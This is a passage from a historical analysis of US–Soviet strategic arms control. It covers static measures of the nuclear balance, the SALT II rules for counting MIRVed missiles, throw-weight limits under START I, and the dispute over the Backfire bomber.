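| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 9 | 486 | 234 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 10 | 0.04 | 128 | 374 |
| Polaris A-3 | 336 | 3, on one target | 0.2 | 202 | 345 |
| SS-7 and SS-8 | 209 | 1 | 5 | 1,045 | 611 |
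| SS-9 | 288 | 1 | 20 | 5,760 | 2,122 |
| SS-11 and SS-13 | 970 | 1 | 1 | 970 | 970 |
| SS-N-6 and SS-N-8 (submarine) | 608 | 1 | 1 | 608 | 608 |

The totals below count each Polaris cluster as one warhead but include all three of its parts in the explosive power.

| Measure, missiles only | United States | Soviet Union | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,710 | 2,075 | Soviet Union, by 21 percent |
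| Warheads | 5,690 | 2,075 | United States, by 2.7 to 1 |
| Megatonnage | 1,636 | 8,383 | Soviet Union, by 5.1 to 1 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 1,967 | 4,311 | Soviet Union, by 2.2 to 1 |

The lead switches sides twice, and its size varies enormously. Errors in the data are unlikely to change which side leads on each measure. Tsipis's count of Soviet launchers is lower than most others, but a higher count would increase the Soviet leads and still leave the United States well ahead in warheads. American yields would have to be more than three times as large to close the gap in equivalent megatonnage.

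The SS-9 missile accounted for much of the Soviet advantage in explosive power. The 288 SS-9s were 14 percent of Soviet missiles but supplied 69 percent of the megatonnage and about half of the equivalent megatonnage. Without them, the Soviet lead would have been about 60 percent in megatonnage and only about 11 percent in equivalent megatonnage.

Adding bombers changes the comparison again. Suppose that 400 B-52s each carried the load the CIA assumed in 1976, four bombs and six short-range missiles, and that each bomb yielded one megaton and each missile 0.2. The aircraft would add about 2,420 equivalent megatons and bring the American total to about 4,390, roughly level with the Soviet missile force. The smaller Soviet bomber force would add something to the Soviet total. The assumption is generous, since it gives every aircraft a full load, but it shows how much the comparison depended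 on which weapons were counted.

None of the four measures accounts for accuracy. Dividing a warhead's equivalent megatonnage by the square of its CEP gives a rough index of its power to destroy silos, and analysts built their exchange measures on similar calculations.

### Whether appearances mattered

Schlesinger based his case for essential equivalence on what people would believe about the strategic balance, not on a fear that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war. He wrote in the same 1974 report that neither side had a disarming first strike or could acquire one in the foreseeable future. Until the late 1960s, he wrote, the American lead was so great that officials could ignore or play down static measures. By 1974 that lead had disappeared in almost every category except warheads, and Soviet spokesmen were telling various audiences about their superiority in ICBMs.

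Schlesinger admitted that he did not know whether Soviet leaders thought these numbers gave them a usable advantage. He warned that future leaders might come to think so, and might press the United States or its allies, expecting them to give way. They would probably discover their mistake in a crisis, but by then it could be too late to avoid a war. He therefore thought it was worth paying for research and development that would keep the illusion from forming. If the talks failed to produce a satisfactory replacement for the Interim Agreement, he added, the Pentagon would have to use static measures in planning American forces.

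In his 1981 report, Brown argued more narrowly that deterrence depends on how Soviet leaders assess the risks of war, and that they would make those assessments "using their models, not ours". This gives the United States a reason to care about a measure it considers misleading, but only if Soviet planners use it.

Kissinger doubted that a numerical lead had any such effect. At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, he asked what strategic superiority was, and what anyone could do with it, at the numbers the two sides had reached. In 1973 he had asked his colleagues what difference the vulnerability of American ICBMs made if bombers and submarine missiles would survive. But he had also told them that an agreement could not leave serious inequalities in delivery vehicles. The two views are compatible, since a number with no military use may still determine whether a treaty passes.

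The Federation of American Scientists, a group of scientists that lobbied on arms policy, attacked the argument from perceptions in April 1975. It pointed out that the United States had never matched the Soviet 50-megaton bomb or the 800 Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Europe, that the Soviet Union had not matched American bombers or warhead numbers, and that neither country had lost standing as a result. The federation thought it ludicrous that Germany, Italy or Nepal would lose confidence in the United States because its missiles had a lower yield-to-weight ratio or were less reliable or accurate. Hardly anyone would notice the ratio, it argued, and even American officials could not measure reliability or accuracy precisely.

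The scientists also accused the Pentagon of a double standard, saying it "simply emphasizes imbalance in whatever kinds of weapons it wants to purchase". The budget statement they were criticizing gave them some grounds. In 1974 Schlesinger had accepted asymmetries as long as they did not all favour the same side. A year later the Pentagon wrote that it could not allow major asymmetries in throw-weight, accuracy, yield-to-weight ratio, reliability and similar factors, partly because of how other countries would perceive them. This comes close to demanding equality on every measure, which gives a defence department no obvious point at which to stop buying weapons.

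If foreign governments could not judge these qualities for themselves, they would most likely learn of an American deficit from American officials. Official warnings that the United States looked weak could therefore help make it look weak. This objection is fairly strong for reliability or yield-to-weight ratio but weaker for launchers, because the unequal ceilings of 1972 were public and Soviet spokesmen could quote them without American help.

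Schlesinger thought his critics were inconsistent. If large asymmetries were harmless, he argued, the American improvements he proposed would not upset the balance or start an arms race either. If asymmetries mattered, the critics ought to explain how they would respond to the Soviet programmes. The federation replied that making missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos was dangerous whatever the overall balance, because it would encourage both sides to fire on warning of an attack.

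Neither side of this debate offered a case in which a government had changed its policy because of a static measure. Robert Kennedy of the Army War College listed the events that, by 1978, were reinforcing the belief that the balance had shifted toward the Soviet Union, including the declining American position in Asia, Soviet gains in Africa, and Washington's inability to manage the oil producers' cartel OPEC. It is hard to see how missile numbers could have caused most of these. People seem to have inferred a nuclear decline partly from political setbacks, which is the reverse of the effect Schlesinger feared. The best-documented political effect of unequal numbers was in the United States, where 56 senators voted in 1972 to ask for equal numbers.

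## SALT II: counting missiles with several warheads

At Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev limited each side to 1,320 MIRVed systems but did not settle how to count them. Since satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a nose cone, the negotiators chose to count a missile as MIRVed if its type had been flight-tested with MIRVs, because the other side could observe those tests.

### One test is enough

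The Americans first had to decide how many times a country could test a missile type with MIRVs before every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, explained to President Ford how a country could get around a limit of five, even though developing a MIRV took 15 to 20 flight tests. The bus, the stage that aims and releases the warheads, can go through its routine while releasing only one. A country could do this on most of its tests, release several warheads on the five permitted tests, and end up with a working MIRV. To prevent this, the treaty would have had to define a MIRV test to include some tests with a single warhead.

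The Verification Panel avoided the difficulty by recommending a threshold of one test. It reasoned that a country that wanted a single-warhead missile had no reason ever to test it with MIRVs. By July 1975 the Soviet side had agreed to count a missile type as MIRVed if it had flown both with MIRVs and with a single warhead. Kissinger (1975) called this a major move in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*.

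The text that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) reproduces it, turns this idea into a type rule with three steps:

1. A missile type is MIRVed if a country has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if it has also flown with one.
2. A launcher type is MIRVed if any launcher of that type has contained or launched such a missile.
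3. Every launcher of that type then counts against the MIRV ceilings, except those used only for testing and training.

The treaty names the missile types that met the first test. The American ones were the Minuteman III, the Poseidon and the new Trident C-4. The Soviet ones were the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 ICBMs and the submarine-launched SS-N-18, which NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979) lists under both their Soviet and American names. All four Soviet missiles had also flown with a single re-entry vehicle. The type rule removed the need to distinguish a silo holding a MIRVed SS-18 from one holding a single-warhead SS-18, which Kissinger had told Ford he saw no way to do.

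The rule still required each side to recognize the other's launcher types from outside. Soviet silos were fairly easy to tell apart, because American officials believed that each new MIRVed ICBM needed silo changes they could identify. Submarines were harder, because the Americans expected the Soviet Union to develop a MIRVed missile that would fit the existing tubes of its Delta-class boats, which would have forced them to assume that any Delta might carry it. The treaty therefore required that launchers and submarines converted after it took effect look different from outside if they carried MIRVed missiles. A silo would start to count once the conversion was unmistakable, and a submarine when it first went to sea afterwards.

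### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was hard to apply at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. A US intelligence estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, lists 120 launchers there in October 1972 for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs. Four years later the fields had 180 launchers. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Kissinger that all 180 were of the type American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but that some apparently held SS-11s. American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each missile. The Soviet delegation said that most of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs.

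Soviet negotiators had just agreed in Geneva to count all other SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers as MIRVed, but they wanted an exception for the two fields. A strict type rule would count all 180 launchers there as MIRVed. Any exception would have meant relying on the Soviet government's own figure for how many SS-19s were there.

Carter raised the issue of the two missile fields with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 23 September 1977. According to the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Gromyko listed the type rule among the big concessions his government had already made. Carter replied that the rule was not a one-sided concession, because without it someone would have to check every missile. He then asked that all the launchers in both fields count as MIRVed.

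Gromyko gave way a few days later and agreed to count every launcher in the two fields. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he described the decision as painful, called the problem "artificially contrived," and insisted that American satellites could tell the launchers apart by their visible features.

The 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers that the treaty allowed. If more than half of them held SS-11s, as the Soviet delegation had said, the Soviet Union was using at least 91 places for missiles without MIRVs. It could replace those SS-11s with SS-19s without adding to the number of launchers counted toward the limit. Each SS-19 carried six warheads instead of one, so 91 silos would gain 455 warheads. The agreement therefore gave the Soviet Union a reason to put MIRVs in silos that did not yet have them.

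The United States also made a concession, on heavy missiles, the largest class of ICBM. Gromyko linked his decision to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on MIRVs for these missiles, so the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on all 308 heavy missiles it was allowed. But Carter had already dropped his demands on heavy missiles on 23 September, before Gromyko gave way on the two fields, so this was not a simple trade.

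The Americans had faced a similar problem. In January 1975 they were planning to put MIRVed missiles in only part of one ICBM complex. If the treaty counted MIRVs by complex, every launcher there would count toward the 1,320 limit, and the United States would exceed it by 1981. Kissinger recommended delaying the deployment for four or five months, at a cost of about $3 million, until the Soviet position was clearer. He also considered proposing that the treaty count American missiles by complex and Soviet ones by changes to their silos.

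The final treaty was more favourable to the United States than that. It counted whole fields as MIRVed only at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The agreed data list 550 American launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs, so no American silo counted as MIRVed because of the missiles in neighbouring silos.

### The ceilings and who had to cut

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) set four ceilings, each on a subset of the weapons covered by the one before. The table compares these ceilings with the agreed data for 1 November 1978, from the Federation of American Scientists.

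| Ceiling | What counted | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers, air-launched ballistic missiles | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,046 | 704 |
| 1,200 | MIRVed missiles only | 1,046 | 704 |
| 820 | MIRVed ICBMs only | 550 | 576 |

The Soviet Union proposed two of the new figures and the United States proposed one. The United States had asked for a limit of 800 MIRVed ICBMs. On 22 September 1977, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko offered 820, on condition that the Americans dropped the question of heavy missiles and accepted the Soviet way of counting bombers with cruise missiles. Carter wanted to cut the overall total to 2,160, and the Soviet Union offered 2,250. For all MIRVed missiles, Carter proposed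 1,200 and Gromyko 1,250. Carter held to the lower number because only bombers with cruise missiles could fill the gap of 120 between it and 1,320. He regarded those bombers as a counterweight to the Soviet heavy missiles.

The ceilings also limited how each side could combine its forces. A country with 820 MIRVed ICBMs could have only 380 MIRVed submarine missiles. The United States already had 496 of those, so unless it gave some up, it could have no more than 704 MIRVed ICBMs.

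The top row gives each side's total of launchers and bombers. The American total was 116 below the first ceiling and 34 above the second. The Soviet total was 104 above the first and 254 above the second. To meet the second ceiling, the Soviet Union had to give up about 10 percent of its delivery vehicles, and the United States 1.5 percent.

The United States could probably have met the limit by scrapping 34 bombers that the Air Force no longer flew. The treaty counted bombers in storage, and the agreed data included 574 American bombers, about 200 more than the 376 that the tables by Norris and colleagues show for the end of 1979. The Soviet Union would have had to remove its first 104 weapons within three to six months of the treaty's entry into force, depending on their kind, and the other 150 during 1981. The treaty never entered into force, so neither deadline applied. In September 1990,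 under START's somewhat different definitions, the Soviet Union still declared 2,500 delivery vehicles.

SALT II would not have required either side to remove any MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union had room for 244 more MIRVed ICBMs and was already using it. On 18 June 1979 it declared 48 more MIRVed launchers than it had in November, while its total number of launchers stayed the same, so it was replacing older missiles with MIRVed ones. If it had scrapped 254 single-warhead missiles to reach 2,250 launchers and replaced another 244 with SS-19s, it would have had 254 fewer launchers but 966 more warheads.

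### Caps on warheads

SALT II limited how many warheads each missile could carry, though it did not count warheads. It again relied on flight tests, and the treaty lists the largest number of re-entry vehicles each MIRVed type had carried in flight by 1 May 1979.

| Missile | Most re-entry vehicles tested |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 |
| Poseidon | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | 7 |
| SS-17 | 4 |
| SS-19 | 6 |
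| SS-18 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 |

These numbers were the caps for ICBMs already tested. The cap for submarine missiles of any type was 14 re-entry vehicles. Each side could also introduce one new type of light ICBM, with up to 10 re-entry vehicles.

The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. Counting the 550 missiles as tested would have given 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. The United States therefore added a statement that it would neither test nor deploy the missile with more than three.

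For the Soviet Union, the caps turned the ceiling on launchers into a rough ceiling on warheads. A force of 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s would have filled its quota of 820 and carried at most 6,152 warheads. Using a new ten-warhead missile instead of the SS-19 would have raised the maximum to 8,200.

The negotiators also had to stop a country from preparing a missile for more warheads than it tested. The treaty counted every manoeuvre a bus made to aim and release a re-entry vehicle, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". An SS-18 that released ten re-entry vehicles and then rehearsed four more releases would have broken the limit. This closed the gap that had worried the Verification Panel in 1975. The treaty also set minimum weights for re-entry vehicles, which made it harder to test a missile with a few very light re-entry vehicles and leave room for more.

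These limits and the type rule both required a definition of "type." An ICBM was a new type if it differed from missiles already tested in its kind of propellant or number of stages, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

### Telemetry

Photographs alone were not enough to check such details. During a test, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use to engineers. The other side can intercept these signals, called telemetry, and work out how heavy the missile is and what its bus is doing. Radar can track re-entry vehicles as they come down, but when the bus only rehearses a release, there is no vehicle to track. The caps therefore depended heavily on what each side could learn from the other's telemetry.

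A country can defeat this by encrypting the signals. In January 1975 the Americans wanted an explicit ban on interfering with the means of checking the MIRV limits, but according to Kissinger's notes they would not raise telemetry encryption in Geneva. By 1978 encryption had become a public controversy. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, describes a charge that the Soviet Union had encrypted telemetry from tests of the shorter-range SS-20. American analysts later decoded the signals and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast and could reach intercontinental range if fuel replaced the ballast. No SALT agreement limited the SS-20, so whether encrypting its telemetry impeded verification depended partly on the range that the telemetry would have revealed.

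The treaty's compromise let each side transmit telemetry however it liked, including in encrypted form. It prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" only when this impeded verification. But the text did not list which measurements the other side needed for verification. American analysts could not easily show that a channel they were unable to read carried anything relevant to the treaty, and Soviet officials could always reply that it did not. The two governments could take such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, their joint body for compliance questions, but it had no power to settle them.

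The United States had also lost monitoring facilities in Iran. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told senators in July 1979 that this was partly why he had withheld his support for the treaty (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). After intelligence briefings in Washington, he was satisfied that the Soviet Union could not commit a "militarily significant" violation, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance, without detection. The CIA's director, William Colby, had used much the same standard in 1975, when he told Ford that only large-scale cheating would matter militarily. The standard was reasonable for judging the danger to the United States, but using it meant accepting that smaller violations might go unnoticed, such as an extra re-entry vehicle on one type of missile, which would breach the treaty even though it might not upset the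 balance.

### What the type rule achieved

The main advantage of the type rule was that it was more likely to overcount MIRVed missiles than to undercount them. It could count a single-warhead missile as MIRVed, but it would miss a MIRVed one only if a test went undetected or a country deployed a missile in an untested form. Both sides could accept some overcounting because each knew its own forces and could plan around the rule.

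Carter was worried about the second possibility, and told Gromyko in the September talks that a country could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs already proven on another type. Gromyko asked since when the United States had been a "technically underdeveloped country". But Carter's concern was sound, because a rule that relies on tests works poorly when a missile and its MIRVs can be combined with little testing. The limit of one new type of ICBM for each side reduced the problem by leaving few new missiles on which to try this.

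The rule also discouraged some tests. If the United States had flown one of its 450 single-warhead Minuteman IIs with MIRVs, all 450 launchers could have counted as MIRVed under the treaty. With the 550 Minuteman IIIs, the total would have been 1,000, or 180 more than the ceiling allowed. But once a type had flown with MIRVs, a country gained nothing under the ceilings by keeping some missiles of that type with one warhead.

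Some American critics objected to counting launchers at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* describes a Soviet exercise in reloading as many as forty SS-18 silos, and argues that the treaty almost encouraged a country to stockpile missiles for a "break out" from its limits. The treaty banned storing extra missiles at launch sites and systems for rapid reloading, but it didn't limit how many missiles a country could build and keep elsewhere. Such a limit would have been much harder to check.

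A more basic weakness was that the ceilings treated all MIRVed missiles alike. A Minuteman III with three warheads and an SS-18 with ten each counted as one missile under the 820 limit. The Soviet Union could deploy 308 SS-18s within that limit, while the United States had no missile of that size.

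## Heavy missiles and throw-weight

The SS-18 worried American critics of SALT II because of both its size and its ten warheads. A missile's owner can change how many warheads it carries, but throw-weight limits how many of a given size it could ever carry, and raising throw-weight much takes a new or heavily modified missile. The critics therefore wanted the treaties to limit throw-weight. They included Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator whose projections of the throw-weight balance later contributed to the argument over the "window of vulnerability", and Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks. In his interviews for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny objects that the negotiators were limiting launchers although "launchers don't kill", and he calls throw-weight "the best measure of a weapon's potential capability".

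### How many warheads an SS-18 could carry

The table below uses treaty data to show how much room the SS-18 had for warheads. Each throw-weight is the missile type's total in the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005), divided by the number of missiles. (The printed SS-18 total has two digits transposed, but the source table's own sum shows the right figure.) The warhead numbers are those START I attributed to each type in 1991, as the Federation of American Scientists lists them. The last column divides the SS-18's throw-weight by each missile's throw-weight per warhead.

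| Missile | Throw-weight (kg) | Attributed warheads | Weight per warhead (kg) | Warheads an SS-18 could carry at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 8,800 | 10 | 880 | 10 |
| SS-19 | 4,350 | 6 | 725 | 12 |
| SS-24 | 4,050 | 10 | 405 | 21 |
| MX (Peacekeeper) | 3,950 | 10 | 395 | 22 |
| Minuteman III | 1,150 | 3 | 383 | 22 |

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built the SS-24, whose warheads were light enough that an SS-18 could have carried about 21 of them. Eleven more warheads on each of the 308 SS-18s would have added 3,388, more than the 2,450 on all American ICBMs in 1990.

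The calculation is rough because the weight per warhead includes a share of the bus and any decoys, whose weight need not grow in proportion to the number of warheads. The SS-18's throw-weight is also uncertain. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet START delegation from 1989, puts it at 7,600 kilograms (Nazarkin, in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*), which would allow 18 warheads at the SS-24's weight per warhead. He adds that the missile's size let it carry decoys and other devices for getting through missile defences, so the Soviet Union had a use for the spare weight besides more warheads.

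### "Heavy" without a definition

The 1972 Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. This kept the Soviet Union from putting SS-9s, or their successors, into the silos of its many smaller missiles. But the agreement did not define "heavy", because the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition. On the day of signature, the American delegation stated unilaterally that the United States would regard an ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, the Soviet SS-11.

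The Soviet Union soon began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger in volume. The SS-19 was a heavy missile by the American test, and critics treated its deployment as a breach of the agreement, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that test. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1975, although it had little legal basis for calling the deployment a violation. The limit on enlarging silos did not rule out the SS-19 either, because designers could fit a bigger missile into a silo by leaving less empty space around it.

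Limiting total throw-weight would have made the "heavy" label matter less. In the autumn of 1972, according to the OSD Historical Office, the Verification Panel considered a ceiling at the Soviet level, at the American level or in between. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be easy to negotiate but of doubtful value to the United States. The American level would have required the Soviet Union to scrap the SS-9 and give up its replacement. Schlesinger later pressed for limits on throw-weight, while Kissinger and his staff preferred limits the Soviet Union was more likely to accept, such as those on launchers and MIRVed missiles. The Vladivostok ceilings limited launchers and MIRVed missiles but not throw-weight.

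### SALT II's definition

SALT II made the SS-19 the upper limit for light ICBMs. The treaty text, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, defines an ICBM as heavy if it exceeds the heaviest existing light ICBM in either launch-weight or throw-weight, and names the SS-19 as that light missile. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its SS-19s as light missiles, and the United States got a definition that would stop the next light missile from being bigger. The treaty also barred any ICBM heavier than the SS-18 and any submarine missile heavier than the SS-19.

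Three other rules barred both sides from building additional fixed ICBM launchers, converting light or pre-1964 launchers into modern heavy ones, or deploying heavy missiles on mobile launchers. The United States had no modern heavy launchers and, under these rules, could not acquire any, while the Soviet Union kept 308. Rowny lists this disparity first among the concessions that led him to oppose the treaty.

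The negotiators also tightened the silo rule. SALT II let a country increase a silo's internal volume by up to 32 percent, the result of a 15 percent increase in diameter (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). Under the 1972 wording, a country might have claimed a 15 percent increase in both diameter and depth, which would have added 52 percent to the volume. The new rule also measured increases from the silo's size on 26 May 1972, or when it entered service if that was later, so successive modernizations could not each add another 32 percent.

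SALT II did not cap total throw-weight, but it based one of its minimum warhead weights on throw-weight. If an existing ICBM type had one warhead and a device for aiming it, that warhead had to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight.

### Cutting the heavy missiles in half

START I replaced the comparison with numerical thresholds. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* classifies an ICBM as heavy if its launch weight exceeds 106,000 kilograms or its throw-weight exceeds 4,350 kilograms. The SS-19's throw-weight is exactly 4,350 kilograms, so the missile that had caused the dispute still counted as light.

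The treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* allowed 154 deployed heavy ICBMs with 1,540 warheads, half the Soviet force of 308 SS-18s. It also limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed ICBMs and SLBMs to 3,600 metric tons, effective seven years after entry into force. The 308 SS-18s had a throw-weight of about 2,710 tons. Keeping 154 would use about 1,355 tons of the Soviet limit and leave about 2,245 for all other missiles. The American force was already below the ceiling, so only the Soviet Union had to reduce its throw-weight.

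According to Nazarkin, the cut in heavy missiles followed from the Soviet Union's own proposal to halve all strategic weapons. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, the Soviet side agreed to halve its SS-18 force too, and it kept to this even though other delivery vehicles were eventually cut by less.

The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists the other restrictions. The Soviet Union would eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years. Neither side could develop new types of heavy missile or raise the launch weight or throw-weight of existing ones. The Soviet Union also could not "download" SS-18s, meaning declare them with fewer warheads. If it could have declared five warheads on each missile instead of ten, it could have kept all 308 missiles within the 1,540-warhead limit and later put the other five back on each.

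In October 1990, the foreign ministers agreed that the Soviet Union could replace heavy-missile silos it had eliminated. Nazarkin privately told his American counterpart, Richard Burt, that one reason was political unrest in Kazakhstan, where 104 SS-18s stood. Days later, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked the Soviet defense minister about the plan, and the minister said there was none. Cheney then spread the charge that the Soviets had deceived Secretary of State James Baker, and only a formal letter from two Soviet ministers settled the matter. The final treaty allowed new silos only in exceptional cases and never more than 154 in all.

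START II would have eliminated heavy missiles altogether but never entered into force, and Russia still had 110 SS-18s in January 2005.

### Measuring throw-weight from flight tests

No satellite can weigh a missile's payload, so START I derived the figure from flights. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight*, the two governments were to do this in three steps:

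1. For each test, add up the weight of everything that separates from the final stage, leaving out the protective shroud and the fuel that stage has burned. Counting starts when the stage is within 1,000 metres per second of its speed at engine cut-off.
2. Take the highest total from any test of that type, and count every missile of the type at that figure.
3. For a new type, compare this with the most that the missile could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 for an SLBM. If the calculated figure is higher, use that.

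Each detail closed off a way of understating the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-Weight Protocol*, which reproduces the American government's explanation, says that a country could otherwise drop a dummy weight just before engine cut-off. The test would then show how the missile performed with a heavier load, but the weight would not count. The third step prevented a country from flying a powerful missile with a light payload and declaring the lower figure. The Soviets excluded the shroud on the grounds that it only protects the payload on the way up, although a country could use a heavy shroud to test extra lifting capacity.

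The protocol also protected a country from having its missiles' throw-weight overcounted. Early test flights can carry extra instruments over shorter distances, as Soviet ones did, so the first seven flights of a new type normally did not count. They did count if the throw-weight on one of them exceeded that of every later flight before deployment by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less.

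START I's telemetry rules made these figures easier to check than they would have been in the 1970s. Each side had to broadcast its telemetry, with limited exceptions, and hand over the tapes and acceleration profiles after every flight. These requirements removed much of the ambiguity in SALT II's rule on encryption.

The definition still caused a dispute over one Soviet missile, the submarine-launched SS-N-23. Under the protocol, throw-weight included a missile's final stage and its remaining fuel if that stage itself aimed and released the warheads. American negotiators believed they had written this rule for the SS-N-23 alone, but late in the talks the Soviet side declared that it had no missile of that design. On 29 July 1991, two days before the signing, the United States agreed to measure the SS-N-23 by the more lenient rule but reserved the right to contest the same treatment for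 any similar future missile.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments treated the initial throw-weight values for existing types as agreed, and the SS-18's value could not change. The values for other existing types could increase by up to 21 percent.

START I also used throw-weight to set a minimum warhead count for most new missile types. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and has flown with three re-entry vehicles of 210 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, which divided by 210 gives 7.6, so each missile counts as having seven warheads. This came close to what the critics had asked for in the 1970s,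 since a missile that could carry more warheads counted for more even if it didn't carry them.

The two sides argued until the last weeks about what counted as a new missile. An existing type could not gain warheads, but a new type received its own warhead count, so a country could escape the limit by calling a modified missile new. Rowny recalls that the Soviets refused to include throw-weight in the definition. Nazarkin recalls that the Americans knew of a Soviet mobile ICBM in development and wanted thresholds high enough that it would count as an existing type. Under the final text, a missile whose throw-weight increased by 21 percent counted as new only if the length of its first stage also changed by at least 5 percent.

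### Whether throw-weight was the right unit

The Soviet lead in throw-weight resulted partly from an American choice. The United States had preferred small missiles since the early 1960s, and Schlesinger told President Ford that Minuteman's small warheads were also meant to signal that the United States did not want to threaten Soviet silos. On this view, the Soviet Union owed no compensation for a weakness the Americans had chosen. Rowny complained that SALT II would have let only one side reconsider its choice. But the treaty allowed the United States a new light missile with ten warheads. The MX carried as many warheads as the SS-18 with less than half the throw-weight, though the SS-18 had room for more.

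Throw-weight also left out bombers, where the United States was stronger. In January 2005 Russia's missiles had a throw-weight of 2,735 tons and America's had 1,795. START I measured a bomber's range with a load of 7,500 kilograms. If that load were added for each of the 243 American and 78 Russian heavy bombers, the United States would lead by about 3,617 tons to 3,320. The American figure includes 81 B-1s that no longer had a nuclear role, and without them Russia would stay ahead. Supporters of throw-weight could reasonably answer that bombers were too slow for the sudden attack they feared. That justifies using throw-weight to judge the danger of a first strike, but not to compare the two forces overall.

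Accuracy was a more serious difficulty. Halving the miss distance raises the rough index of silo-killing power described earlier as much as multiplying the yield by eight. The Pentagon's own representatives argued in the Verification Panel's 1972 discussions that accurate guidance would eventually remove the need for high yields, and so for large throw-weights. They concluded that only limits on accuracy could protect Minuteman, though such limits would have been very hard to verify. Throw-weight still mattered once a side had accurate warheads, because a bigger missile could carry more of them. Kissinger warned Nixon that the Soviet throw-weight advantage would become a real threat to Minuteman as the Soviet MIRV programme went ahead.

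The number of warheads per ton of throw-weight also varied. The American Trident II and the Soviet SS-N-23 both had a throw-weight of 2,800 kilograms, but START I attributed eight warheads to the first and four to the second. Russia later declared six warheads for the Bulava, a submarine missile with a provisional throw-weight of 1,150 kilograms, according to *Bulava has six warheads* (2006). To calculate the most warheads a force could carry from its throw-weight, one also had to assume a minimum warhead weight, which changed with technology.

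The critics' case therefore depended on whether the Soviet Union would use the SS-18's spare capacity. In the 1990 data the missile counted as having ten warheads, as in 1979. This may mean that Soviet planners never wanted 20 or more on one missile, or that SALT II's cap of ten, which both governments said they would observe until 1986, held them back.

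## The Backfire bomber: what counts as strategic

SALT II defined "strategic" differently for each kind of weapon. In the American Presidency Project's text of the treaty, a land-based missile is intercontinental if its range exceeds 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the north-western Soviet border. A ballistic missile on a nuclear-powered submarine counts whatever its range. For bombers, the treaty listed types: the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Bear and Bison, and any other aircraft that carried long-range cruise missiles or could in future do a heavy bomber's job as well as these. The negotiators left out the Tu-22M, a newer Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, after arguing about it for more than four years.

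The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what makes a weapon strategic: its range, its planned mission, where it is based or the targets it can hit. Each government tended to prefer the answer that exempted its own aircraft.

### Forward-based systems and "equal security"

When the talks opened in 1969, the Soviet delegation wanted to count any weapon that could strike the other side's homeland, wherever it was launched from. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) explains that this definition would have included forward-based systems, among them American fighter-bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. The Americans replied that these aircraft offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces, and that limiting them in a treaty between two countries would cause trouble within NATO.

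The Soviet claim rested on a principle that Soviet negotiators called "equality and equal security". They held that two countries with equal arsenals were not equally secure if one also faced hostile nuclear forces close to its borders. At Vladivostok in 1974, according to the State Department record, Brezhnev complained to Ford that they were discussing missile numbers when they should be ensuring "mutual security". He brought up the forward-based systems, the American bases in Japan, and French missiles that could reach the Soviet Union but not the United States. But he had already agreed with Kissinger to leave the forward-based systems aside.

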